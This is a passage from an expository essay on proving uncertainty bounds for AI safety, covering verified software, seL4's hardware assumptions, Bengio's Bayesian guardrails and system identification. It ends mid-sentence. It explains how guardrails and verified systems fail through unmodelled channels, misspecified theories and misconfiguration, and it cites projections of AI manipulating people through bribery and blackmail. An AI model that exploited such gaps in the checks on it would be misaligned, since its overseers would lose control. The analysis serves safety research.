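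This statement is about software and hardware and involves no biology. An AI system trying to make a new pathogen could not get it through the gatekeeper by arguing that the pathogen was harmless.

Somebody still needs biological knowledge to decide which sequences go on the list. They also have to consider combinations, since a customer could order several individually harmless fragments and join them in a laboratory. The restriction is also severe, because there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 bases, and almost anything a researcher newly designs will be missing from the list. The approach would suit a hospital that makes the same few diagnostic tests every day much better than a laboratory that develops vaccines.

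The DNA the machine makes also doesn't always match the sequence its software specifies. If it gets one base in 500 wrong at random, about 18% of its 100-base strands will contain at least one error, and most of those strands won't be on the list. Random errors are very unlikely to produce a pathogen, so this may not matter for safety. But the theorem only covers the sequence in the computer's memory, so any claim about the DNA itself needs a separate argument.

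### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Software has no such gap between the sequence and the molecule, and it provides the best current evidence for bounds by design. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported using Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), but this project took a few weeks. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

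The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof, and the small trusted core of a proof assistant called Rocq checked it. This succeeded for 239 entry points, and for each one the theorem rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions on every permitted input. The number of permitted inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tried them all.

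EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the premises:

- The program runs on a modelled RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open standard for the instructions that a processor can execute.
- It runs as a Linux process, and Linux behaves as the model describes.
- It has a single thread, so no other part of the program changes its memory at the same time.
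- It has a fixed amount of memory.
- Its input is smaller than 64 megabytes.

A developer can make some of these premises true. A few lines of code can reject any input of 64 megabytes or more, so nobody has to estimate how often large inputs arrive. The developer can also run the library in a process with one thread. Designing a system to need few bounds in this way works very well for premises like these.

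The processor is harder to account for. Most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm processors, which run different machine code, so the theorems do not cover the copies of these libraries that most people run. Other researchers are working on that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a whole Linux process running an x86 program. Leip explains that proving things about the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem also did, removes the need to trust the compiler. The model of the processor must still be trusted, and x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

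The theorems also fall short of proving that a library is safe. A library could still return a wrong answer without crashing, or contain a bug that none of the entry points reaches. Claude patched bugs it found, so a proof about a patched library does not protect someone who still has the old version.

Like Ammann, Tolmach and Klaus (2026, *The proof is in the spec*) see specifications and assumptions as the new bottleneck. They write for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still need help, but the record of verified software supports their view.

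### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must cooperate even when some fail or messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some gave clients wrong results, and some invalidated the proven guarantees. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about the parts that nobody had verified.

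*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a message to a mailing list about system safety, quotes the paper's finding that there were no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate. Fonseca and colleagues had spent more than eight months on the search and had looked specifically for protocol bugs. All 16 bugs they found were in the specifications, the tools, or the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the rest of the machine.

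MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, explains how a verified system can fail even when every step of its proof is correct. The system still uses an unverified operating system to send its messages, and its specification may be too strong or too weak. For instance, a designer might assume that each request takes effect at most once, although the surrounding code can deliver it twice. If the request is a payment, the customer pays twice.

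Recent cases follow the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been written and verified in the proof language Lean. The verified code had no memory errors, but there was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that the program needs to run.

A machine-checked proof also depends on the proof checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus, very short proof of the theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic and Theorem used Rocq, so this bug did not affect their results. Checking the same proof with two independently written checkers would make such an error much less likely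 to go unnoticed, with little extra effort.

In these studies, verification removed the bugs it was meant to remove, and the remaining risk was at the boundary between the proof and everything outside it. This suggests that most of ε lies at that boundary, but the studies only count bugs, which doesn't give a value for ε.

### What seL4 assumes about hardware

The developers of seL4 have described that boundary unusually well. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. When Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) first proved that its code matched its specification, they assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were all correct. Later work verified the compiled program on some processors, so the proof for those processors no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

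seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. They also assume that the processor's caches, which keep copies of recently used data, do not affect what the kernel does. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.

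Most of these assumptions could be checked, and a list this short is an achievement for an operating system. But one is false. The proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, and the developers write that they "know this not to be the case."

The channels missing from the model include timing. Suppose two programs take turns on one processor and share its cache. The first program uses a secret to decide which parts of memory to read, and the data it reads pushes some of the second program's data out of the cache. When the second program runs again, it times its own reads. It can use the slow reads to identify which of its data was pushed out, and so learn something about the secret. The kernel correctly prevents the second program from reading the first program's memory throughout, but the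 information leaks through read times, which the model leaves out.

In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that used timing differences to read protected data on a large share of the world's processors. The chips had followed their published instruction sets, which specified what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. Hardly anyone had treated timing as part of the computer's behaviour.

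An obvious defence is to clear the cache and similar components whenever the processor switches between programs. Sison (2026) reports that Qian Ge, another seL4 researcher, found that an x86 processor and two Arm processors had no instruction to clear many of these components. Some of the components could not be switched off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. A kernel developer can't fix this with a better proof, because the chip lacks the necessary function. Sison and others are now adding hardware requirements to seL4's proofs so that chip makers know what to build.

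The original theorem still held, but it proved less than a casual reader would have thought. It showed only that secrets do not leak through the channels included in the model. Errors from an incomplete model are easier to repair in a designed system than in a natural one, because people can change the next chip but not how a virus enters a cell.

### Configuration

A bound by design also depends on people installing the system as designed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

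A proof that assumed isolation would not have applied, even though no law of physics or chip design was at fault. A machine can check that assumption, for example by trying to reach an outside address before each test and refusing to start if it gets an answer. This check catches only the connections somebody thought to try, but it is better than only stating the assumption in a document.

### Software that acts on the world

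Designed digital systems are the most favourable case for an uncertainty bound, so ARIA's turn to cybersecurity makes sense. But most of the harms people fear from AI happen outside the computer. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed drone, whose hardware lets it fly only in a permitted area, shows how far bounds by design extend.

Suppose the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At top speed, it needs 40 metres to stop. If its software takes half a second to react, it travels another 10 metres, and if its satellite receiver can be wrong by 5 metres, it has to begin this process 55 metres from the edge of the area. The top speed and reaction time come from the design, and the formula for the stopping distance comes from physics. Given these numbers, a verifier can prove that the drone stays inside the area.

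In a strong wind the drone may need more than 40 metres. The designer can't control the wind, so someone has to measure it or ask a meteorologist for a limit. The designer doesn't control the satellite signal either. An attacker who broadcasts false signals could shift the drone's apparent position by 500 metres, which would make the 55-metre margin useless. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend comparing several sensors. This helps if an attacker can't deceive them all at once, which is a further assumption.

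Human behavior is even harder to bound, because people have no published design rules and don't correct small errors as digital circuits do, by restoring each signal to a 0 or 1. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI systems to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and they want provable contracts so that small groups don't control dangerous decisions. A contract might require digital signatures from five officials before a laboratory can release a sample. The hardware can verify, with a negligible chance of error, that all five keys signed the request, but not that nobody lied to the officials about what was in the sample.

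## Bounds from Bayesian beliefs over many models

Where neither physical law nor design settles how the world will behave, a modeller can keep several theories and weight each one by the evidence. In Bayesian statistics, every theory starts with a prior probability, its plausibility before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the theories' posterior probabilities.

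Suppose the engineer has two theories about the tank. In the calm theory, the disturbance at each step is a random number between −0.4 and 0.4. The jolt theory is the same, except that about one step in 10,000 brings a disturbance of 2, which always pushes the tank past its limit. The engineer starts with 50% confidence in each. After 1,000 steps without a jolt, confidence in the jolt theory has fallen only to 47.5%, because under that theory about 90% of 1,000-step runs have no jolt. After 100,000 steps without a jolt, it has fallen to about 0.005%.

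Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes deriving safety bounds from Bayesian beliefs. An AI system would assign probabilities to many theories of the world and block another AI's action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicted too much harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) compares the theories to a committee of wise people. Every member's theory fits the data and one member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can't underestimate the harm from an action if it always adopts the highest estimate, whereas an average could fall below the correct estimate because of the other members' lower ones. Real theories are not all equally credible, so the guardrail also needs a rule for which ones to ignore.

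### The theorem for independent data

The bound assumes a list of theories, possibly infinite, that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, its posterior tends to 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

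Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory's product of posterior and predicted harm can equal or exceed the true theory's only if it predicts at least as much harm. The theory with the largest product therefore does not underestimate the harm.

But the theorem doesn't give the value of N, so a user can't tell whether there is enough data. Independence is also unrealistic for an AI agent, whose actions affect what it observes next.

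### The theorem for dependent data

Without independence, the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to collapse. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at every step.

This δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, so it corresponds to ε in the earlier formula δ + ε.

The result holds because one divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share. Such a share has at most a δ chance of growing to 1/δ times its starting price, because otherwise people could make money on average by buying it and selling when it got there. The quantity grows by a factor of 1/δ when the posterior falls to δ times the prior, so the chance of that fall is also at most δ.

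The guardrail uses this result to rank theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at every step. The highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true probability of harm.

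This bound covers the whole run at once, so it doesn't weaken over time as (1 − ε)ⁿ does. It is also a real upper bound on harm, with a failure probability that comes from a theorem. It still depends on judgement about the prior, because someone has to set α below δ times the prior probability of the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

### What the guarantee costs

If the true theory has a prior of one in a billion and δ is 0.01, then α must be below 10⁻¹¹. The guardrail has to take into account every theory with a posterior of 10⁻¹¹ or more, and any one of them can cause it to block an action.

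A prior of one in a billion is also generous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes Bengio's later design, a theory's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each bit halves the prior, one in a billion corresponds to about 30 bits, or fewer than four characters of ordinary text. A theory 125 characters long would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹.

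With such a low threshold, far-fetched theories can block almost anything. Suppose the data have singled out the true theory, and a variant of it makes the same predictions except that one particular action causes a disaster. If nobody has tried that action, the data fit both theories equally well, and the variant is less probable only because the exception takes extra bits to state. An exception of 20 bits makes the variant about a million times less probable than the true theory, but its probability is still far above 10⁻¹¹. In general, the guardrail must take into account any untested exception that takes no more bits to state than the whole true theory does. A true theory of anything complicated is long, so nearly every new action would have an exception short enough to block it, and the bound would be vacuous.

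Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest the AI could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The demonstrations would refute exceptions about things the mentor has done, but they would help less with actions nobody has tried, which may be the ones people most want from an advanced AI.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten features, visible to the agent, that are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features earn a point. The reward for an action is its number of points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the actions worth the most points are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent initially treats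 all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes. With α close to zero, the guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely blew up but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions, and the agent often blew up. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

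With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about one in 100,000. If α is above about one in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore seems to give a guarantee only at settings where the agent could do very little. The game was also a favourable test, because the true theory was certain to be among those considered and there were few enough to check them all.

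For comparison, the researchers included a guardrail that was given the true theory. Even this guardrail allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 actions in a row at that risk have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

### Scientist AI

Bengio now pursues the approach at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a design in which a world model generates theories of cause and effect and weights them by their posteriors. A neural network answers questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. The system has no goals and takes no actions of its own, but it could serve as a guardrail on AI agents that do. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the principle as separating an understanding of the world from preferences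 about it.

The design also treats the safety specification as uncertain. A rule such as "do not harm anyone" has many possible readings, and the guardrail would block an action that was too likely to violate any plausible one. In guaranteed safe AI as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a single mathematical specification has to capture the intended meaning. The short-term plan is to build a guardrail by further training an existing language model, but the full version would be trained from scratch.

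*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more detailed mathematical account. The predictor's training data distinguish what somebody claimed from what somebody measured. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data record that the website made the claim, and the predictor has to work out separately whether it is true. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. During use, a guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer.

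Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by how far they are from the Bayesian posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

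Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Experiments could show that R is large, by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but experiments alone couldn't show that R is small.

Bengio and colleagues present LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal safety case, but they write that safety is relative to the Bayesian posterior and not to the truth. They leave open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also exclude deliberate misuse, the safety of any agent that people build on top of the predictor, and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem is about whether the predictor would mislead its users in a coordinated way. An uncertainty bound also has to cover honest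 mistakes, and the paper gives no figure for those.

The guardrail has also changed since 2024. It previously used the risk under the worst plausible theory, but now it compares an approximate average of the risk over all theories with a conservative threshold. If a theory with a posterior probability of 1% predicts certain disaster and the others predict none, the average risk is 1%, whereas the worst-case rule would give 100%. Averaging makes the system much more usable, but the 2024 upper bound doesn't apply to an average.

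### When the true theory is not on the list

The 2024 theorems and the 2026 account both assume that one of the listed theories is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by letting theories use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This is a good answer in principle, but in practice a system can consider only some of these theories and may leave out the one that matters, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did when they overlooked how lithium-7 would react.

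Misspecification can make the guardrail understate the risk. Suppose a machine fails on 1% of its runs, but the only two theories on the list predict failure rates of 0.5% and 5%. If the machine fails 10 times in 1,000 runs, the evidence favours the 0.5% theory by about eight billion to one, so the guardrail drops the other theory and reports half the true risk. Collecting more data doesn't correct the error, because it further strengthens the support for the 0.5% theory.

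Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior from independent data can still settle on the theories closest to it. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which reflects how well a theory predicts the data on average. The 0.5% theory is the closest by this measure, so the best available theory can still underestimate harm.

Sometimes the posterior doesn't favour the best theory available. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen fitted standard regression models to simulated data. The models assumed the same amount of noise at every point, but about half of the simulated points had none. One of the models had the right underlying curve, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved towards more complicated models that made worse predictions.

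This happened because a mixture of bad models can fit the data better than any single model on the list, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to the models in such a mixture. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy was to reduce the influence of each data point by an amount learned from the data, and it worked well in their simulations. Bayesian methods often cope with slightly wrong models, so the result is no reason to abandon them. But the error here was a common assumption about noise, and a high posterior did not indicate it.

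### When the computer cannot consider every theory

Even if the true theory is on the list, a computer has to find it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Each mountain stands for a group of good theories, and the searcher can measure the height only at the current spot. Experience helps the searcher guess where to look next, but nobody can be sure of having found every mountain without visiting everywhere.

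Missing even one theory matters most for worst-case guardrails, because that theory may be the one that predicts disaster. A program that drew theories at random from the posterior would need about 10¹¹ draws on average to find a particular theory with a posterior probability of 10⁻¹¹. At 1,000 draws a second, that would take about three years. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching directly for plausible theories that predict harm. This could be far quicker, but if the search finds none, the user still doesn't know whether any exist.

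As a sensible precaution, the designers of Scientist AI would give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. For smaller errors, they would put confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities and tighten the guardrail's threshold when the intervals are wide. They also expect the estimates to approach the correct Bayesian answer as computing power grows. This is useful, but it doesn't establish how large the error is with today's computing power, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues left measuring that error to future work.

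### When worse data look safer

Even if the list of models is complete and the computation exact, a Bayesian probability can mislead people who use it as a measure of safety. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) identifies this problem in how satellite operators estimate collision risk.

Operators use tracking data to estimate how far apart two satellites will be at their closest approach. They usually treat the errors as normally distributed and calculate the probability that the true distance is less than the satellites' combined radius, R. Suppose the best estimate is a direct hit, so that the estimated miss distance is zero, and the position error has a standard deviation of S in each direction. Then

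P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

For a combined radius of 20 metres, the results are:

| Position error S | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 86% |
| 200 m | 0.5% |
| 2,000 m | 0.005% |

Worse tracking spreads the probability over a larger area, so less of it falls on the small disc in which the satellites would collide, even though they are no safer. According to Balch and colleagues, errors of hundreds of metres are normal, and forecasts made more than a week ahead can be wrong by kilometres. An operator whose satellite is about to be hit will therefore often compute a high probability that it is safe.

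Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A group at NASA treats a computed probability of collision above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when the position error is ten times the combined radius, and 65% when it is twenty times. Beyond about 34 times, it would catch none, because the computed probability could never reach the threshold.

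Balch and colleagues call the general problem false confidence, which is strong assurance in a false claim from a method that is working as designed. Their theorem covers nearly every method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over an unknown quantity. For any confidence level below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is some false claim to which the method will give at least that much confidence at least that often.

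To prove it, they choose a region around the true value so small that the distribution rarely puts much probability inside it. The false claim that the true value lies outside the region then usually gets nearly all the probability. They trace the problem to the rule that probabilities add up to one. Any probability that doesn't go to "collision" has to go to "no collision", even when the data are too poor to support either.

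Their remedy is to draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite's estimated position and to manoeuvre if the regions overlap. In the simple case above, an operator who wanted to miss at most 1% of real collisions would have to move whenever the estimated distance was below about 630 metres for S = 200, or 6.1 kilometres for S = 2,000. Poor data then make operators more cautious, but many of their manoeuvres are unnecessary.

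A guardrail that averages over theories can have the same weakness when the harm is very specific and the data are poor. Bengio's 2024 worst-case rule is more robust here. We can divide the possible positions into cells the size of the collision disc and treat each cell as a theory. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the collision cell has the highest posterior, however small. The rule always keeps the most probable theory, so it would block the manoeuvre that led there.

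### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can answer that the computed probability is correct for the question it addresses. If satellites are spread out as the formula assumes, about one in 20,000 passes with an estimated direct hit and an error of 2,000 metres will end in a collision. The false confidence theorem is about cases where a collision is coming, but the operator doesn't know whether this is one of them. The Bayesian is measuring the share of reassuring forecasts that turn out wrong, while the theorem is about the share of real collisions that get a reassuring forecast. These are different error rates, and a safety guarantee may need to limit both.

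An operator may also have reason to act when the probability is low. If the satellite is worth $500 million, a 0.005% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $25,000. Better tracking might cost less than that, in which case a Bayesian operator would pay for it before deciding whether to move. On this view, the operator would be wrong to treat a probability based on poor data as final.

The most constructive reply is to change the prior. The standard formula corresponds to a prior that treats every position as equally likely. Because the collision disc is such a small part of the sky, this prior makes a collision almost impossible before any data arrive. If the operator instead starts with a 1% probability of collision and spreads the other 99% evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, an estimated direct hit gives a collision probability of about 93% when the position error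 is 200 metres, and about 11% when it is 2,000 metres. As the error grows further, the probability falls towards the initial 1% rather than towards zero.

The theorem still applies to this new distribution, but the false confidence now concerns much finer claims, about exact positions within the disc, which the operator has no reason to care about. Balch and colleagues accept that people must check case by case whether the affected claims matter in practice. But the reply depends on having a good reason for the 1%. Satellite operators could look for one in their records of past close approaches. No such records exist for an AI system's first attempt at a new kind of action, so the prior would have to come from the same experts whose intervals so often miss the truth.

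## Bounds estimated from measurements: system identification

An engineer who trusts neither the experts nor a prior can run the tank and record what happens. System identification is the branch of engineering that fits dynamic models, which describe how a system changes over time, to recorded inputs and outputs. For the tank, the inputs might be heater settings and the outputs temperatures. A safety proof also needs a bound on the fitted model's error, which is harder to get than the model itself.

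### Noise and models that are too simple

A fitted model can be wrong because the readings were noisy or because its equation is too simple for the system. Taking more readings reduces the error from noise, and if the readings are independent, quadrupling their number cuts that error in half. Extra readings don't remove the error that comes from an equation with the wrong form.

Suppose the heat from an electric heater rises with the square of the voltage, but the engineer fits a straight line. Full voltage counts as 1 and gives 1 unit of heat. If the readings cover the voltages from 0 to 1 evenly, the best line is

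heat = voltage − 1/6.

This line is wrong by about 0.17 at both ends of the range, however many readings the engineer takes. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the true relation is a straight line, so with 10,000 readings and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it gives about 0.0025 at the ends, less than a sixtieth of the actual error. If the engineer later doubles the voltage, the line predicts 1.8 units of heat, but the heater gives 4.

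Lennart Ljung, a Swedish control theorist, proposed a way to find what a simple model has missed. The engineer subtracts the model's predictions from the measurements and fits a second, more flexible model to the remainder. Ljung called this second model a model error model. If the first model missed only noise, the remainder should be unrelated to the inputs. In the heater example, the remainder is positive at low and high voltages and negative in between. A flexible second model would pick up this curve, and the engineer could use that model, plus a margin for its own error, to bound the error of the straight line.

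The check takes little effort, and there is no good reason to skip it. However, somebody has to choose the form of the second model too, and that model describes behavior only at the voltages in the data. The check would not have revealed the engineer's problem with doubling the voltage.

### Keeping every value that fits

Set-membership estimation produces a bound directly. The engineer assumes a limit on the noise and keeps every parameter value consistent with all the data under that limit.

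Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2.0 and the engineer takes two readings, 2.3 and 1.9. If the noise never exceeds 0.4, the first reading means that the value is between 1.9 and 2.7, and the second that it is between 1.5 and 2.3. Only values from 1.9 to 2.3 fit both. Other assumed limits give other sets:

| Assumed noise limit | Values that fit both readings | Includes the true value, 2.0? |
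|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 to 2.3 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 2.05 to 2.15 | No |
| 0.15 | None | No |

The limit of 0.25 is wrong, because the first reading was off by 0.3. But the engineer may well prefer it, because it gives a set a quarter as wide as the correct limit does. Only a limit below 0.2 reveals the mistake, by leaving the set empty. Any limit of at least 0.2 but below 0.3 gives a set that looks precise but excludes the true value.

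More readings will often reveal the error, but not always. Suppose the sensor reads 0.1 too high and has random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. Its readings fall between 1.9 and 2.3. With an assumed limit of 0.25, the values from 2.05 to 2.15 fit every possible reading, so the set never becomes empty even though it excludes the true value, 2.0.

The method works the same way for a dynamic system. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the factor a in the tank's equation, x(t+1) = a x(t) + w(t), but assumes |w| ≤ 0.4. If x goes from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step, then a is between 0.125 and 1.125. A step starting from x = 0.1 leaves a range eight units wide, too wide to be useful. The most informative experiments therefore push the tank towards its safety limit.

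*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) gives rates at which the uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate, which had been an open question for linear systems. These results don't supply the limit on the noise, and *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) lists learning a tight limit as future work.

*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard limit on noise with the assumption that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large values are at least as rare as under some normal distribution. The resulting parameter set contains the true parameters with high probability instead of certainty. The assumption is more realistic for many sensors because it allows large errors, but it still requires errors to become rare quickly enough as they get larger.

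### Identification for robust control

Robust control is the design of controllers that work for every system within a stated distance of a nominal model. Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett (1991) pointed out in *Fundamentals of control-oriented system identification* that nearly all robust control methods need explicit worst-case bounds on the model's error. They argued that system identification should therefore produce such bounds.

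*Control oriented system identification* (1991) presents a method that needs three limits in advance: one on the noise, one on how strongly the system can respond to an input, and one on how stable the system is, which determines how quickly its response must die away. The paper describes this as minimal prior information, and it is hard to see how a method could need much less. Every experiment ends, so the engineer has to assume something about what the system would have done afterwards.

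In the tank example, a brief disturbance of size 1 moves x by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, so its effects over all steps add up to 2. A constant disturbance of 0.4 therefore takes x towards 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, as before. Now suppose that some heat also soaks into the tank's insulation and slowly returns. This adds an effect of only 0.01 at first, but it fades by just 1% per step. An engineer who records ten steps could easily mistake it for noise, yet over all steps it adds up to 1. A constant disturbance of 0.4 would then take x towards 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is outside the safe range. An engineer who assumed that every response halves at each step would have ruled out the slow effect without measuring it.

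Data can at least test the three limits. Chen, Nett and Fan (1995), in *Worst case system identification in H∞*, developed a way to gain confidence that prior information of this type "is not invalid". The double negative is accurate, because data can contradict a limit, but a limit that passes the test may still be false. The assumption about the tank's responses would probably pass a ten-step test.

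Worst-case bounds can also require a lot of data. Venkatesh and Dahleh note in *Classical system identification in a deterministic setting* that if the noise can be anything within its limit, identification gives conservative bounds and needs an exponential amount of data. One reason is that such noise could cancel the effect the engineer is trying to measure. Random noise is unlikely to do so for long, so statistical methods can work with less data.

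### How many experiments are enough

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, calculated how much data a statistical method needs. The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard control problem, in which a controller has to keep a linear system near its target at the lowest average cost. The cost grows with the square of the departure from the target and the square of the control effort. The system follows

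x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where x is now a list of n numbers that describe the system, u is a list of p control inputs, w is random noise, and A and B are unknown tables of numbers. Dean and colleagues estimate A and B from experiments, bound the error in the estimates, and design a controller for the worst case within those bounds.

In each of N experiments, the engineer starts the system at zero and drives it with random inputs. The theorem uses only the last step of each experiment, which keeps the data points independent. Let ε again be the chance that the bounds fail. If N is at least 8(n + p) + 16 ln(4/ε), then with probability at least 1 − ε,

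error in B ≤ 16 (σ_w/σ_u) √((n + 2p) ln(36/ε) / N),

where σ_w and σ_u are the standard deviations of the noise and the inputs. The error is the most by which the estimate could misjudge the effect of an input of size 1. A bound of the same form holds for A at the same time, and it is tighter for systems that are easy to push in every direction. Stable, heavily damped systems are therefore easy to control but hard to estimate, as Dean and colleagues observe, while unstable ones are the reverse.

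The test system has three state variables and three inputs, with σ_w and σ_u both equal to 1. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 119 experiments. With 119, it bounds the error in B at about 11, although the true effect of an input of size 1 is only 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million experiments.

Raising confidence in an error bound takes much less data than tightening the bound. Cutting the failure probability ε from 5% to one in a billion less than doubles the error bound, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. But the one in a billion covers only the chance of an unlucky sample from a linear system with normally distributed noise. If there is a 1% chance that the system isn't close enough to linear, the overall failure probability is about 1%, and further experiments of the same kind may not reduce it.

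Because the theorem's bound is so loose, Dean and colleagues instead estimated the errors in their simulations with a method called the bootstrap. They generated artificial data from the fitted model, fitted a new model to those data, and repeated this 2,000 times to measure how much the results varied. The resulting estimates were about twice the true errors, far tighter than the theorem's bound. But because the artificial data come from the fitted linear model, the bootstrap can't reveal that the real system isn't linear. For mission-critical systems, Dean and colleagues refer readers back to the theorem.

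They repeated the whole identification procedure 100 times and compared their controller with a naive one that treated the estimates as exact. After 60 experiments, the naive controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases. It often performed better than the robust controller when it worked, but the user got no warning when it failed. An advantage of stating error bounds, provided they are correct, is that the robust method finds no solution when they are too wide, so the engineer knows to collect more data.

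### When the shape of the function is unknown

Engineers often don't know whether an effect follows a straight line, a quadratic or some other curve. They can fit it without choosing an equation by using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They still have to choose a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. At every input x, the method returns a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the data and grows further away.

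The standard deviation expresses a Bayesian belief, whereas a safety proof needs a bound that holds for the one real function f. Theorems provide one of the form

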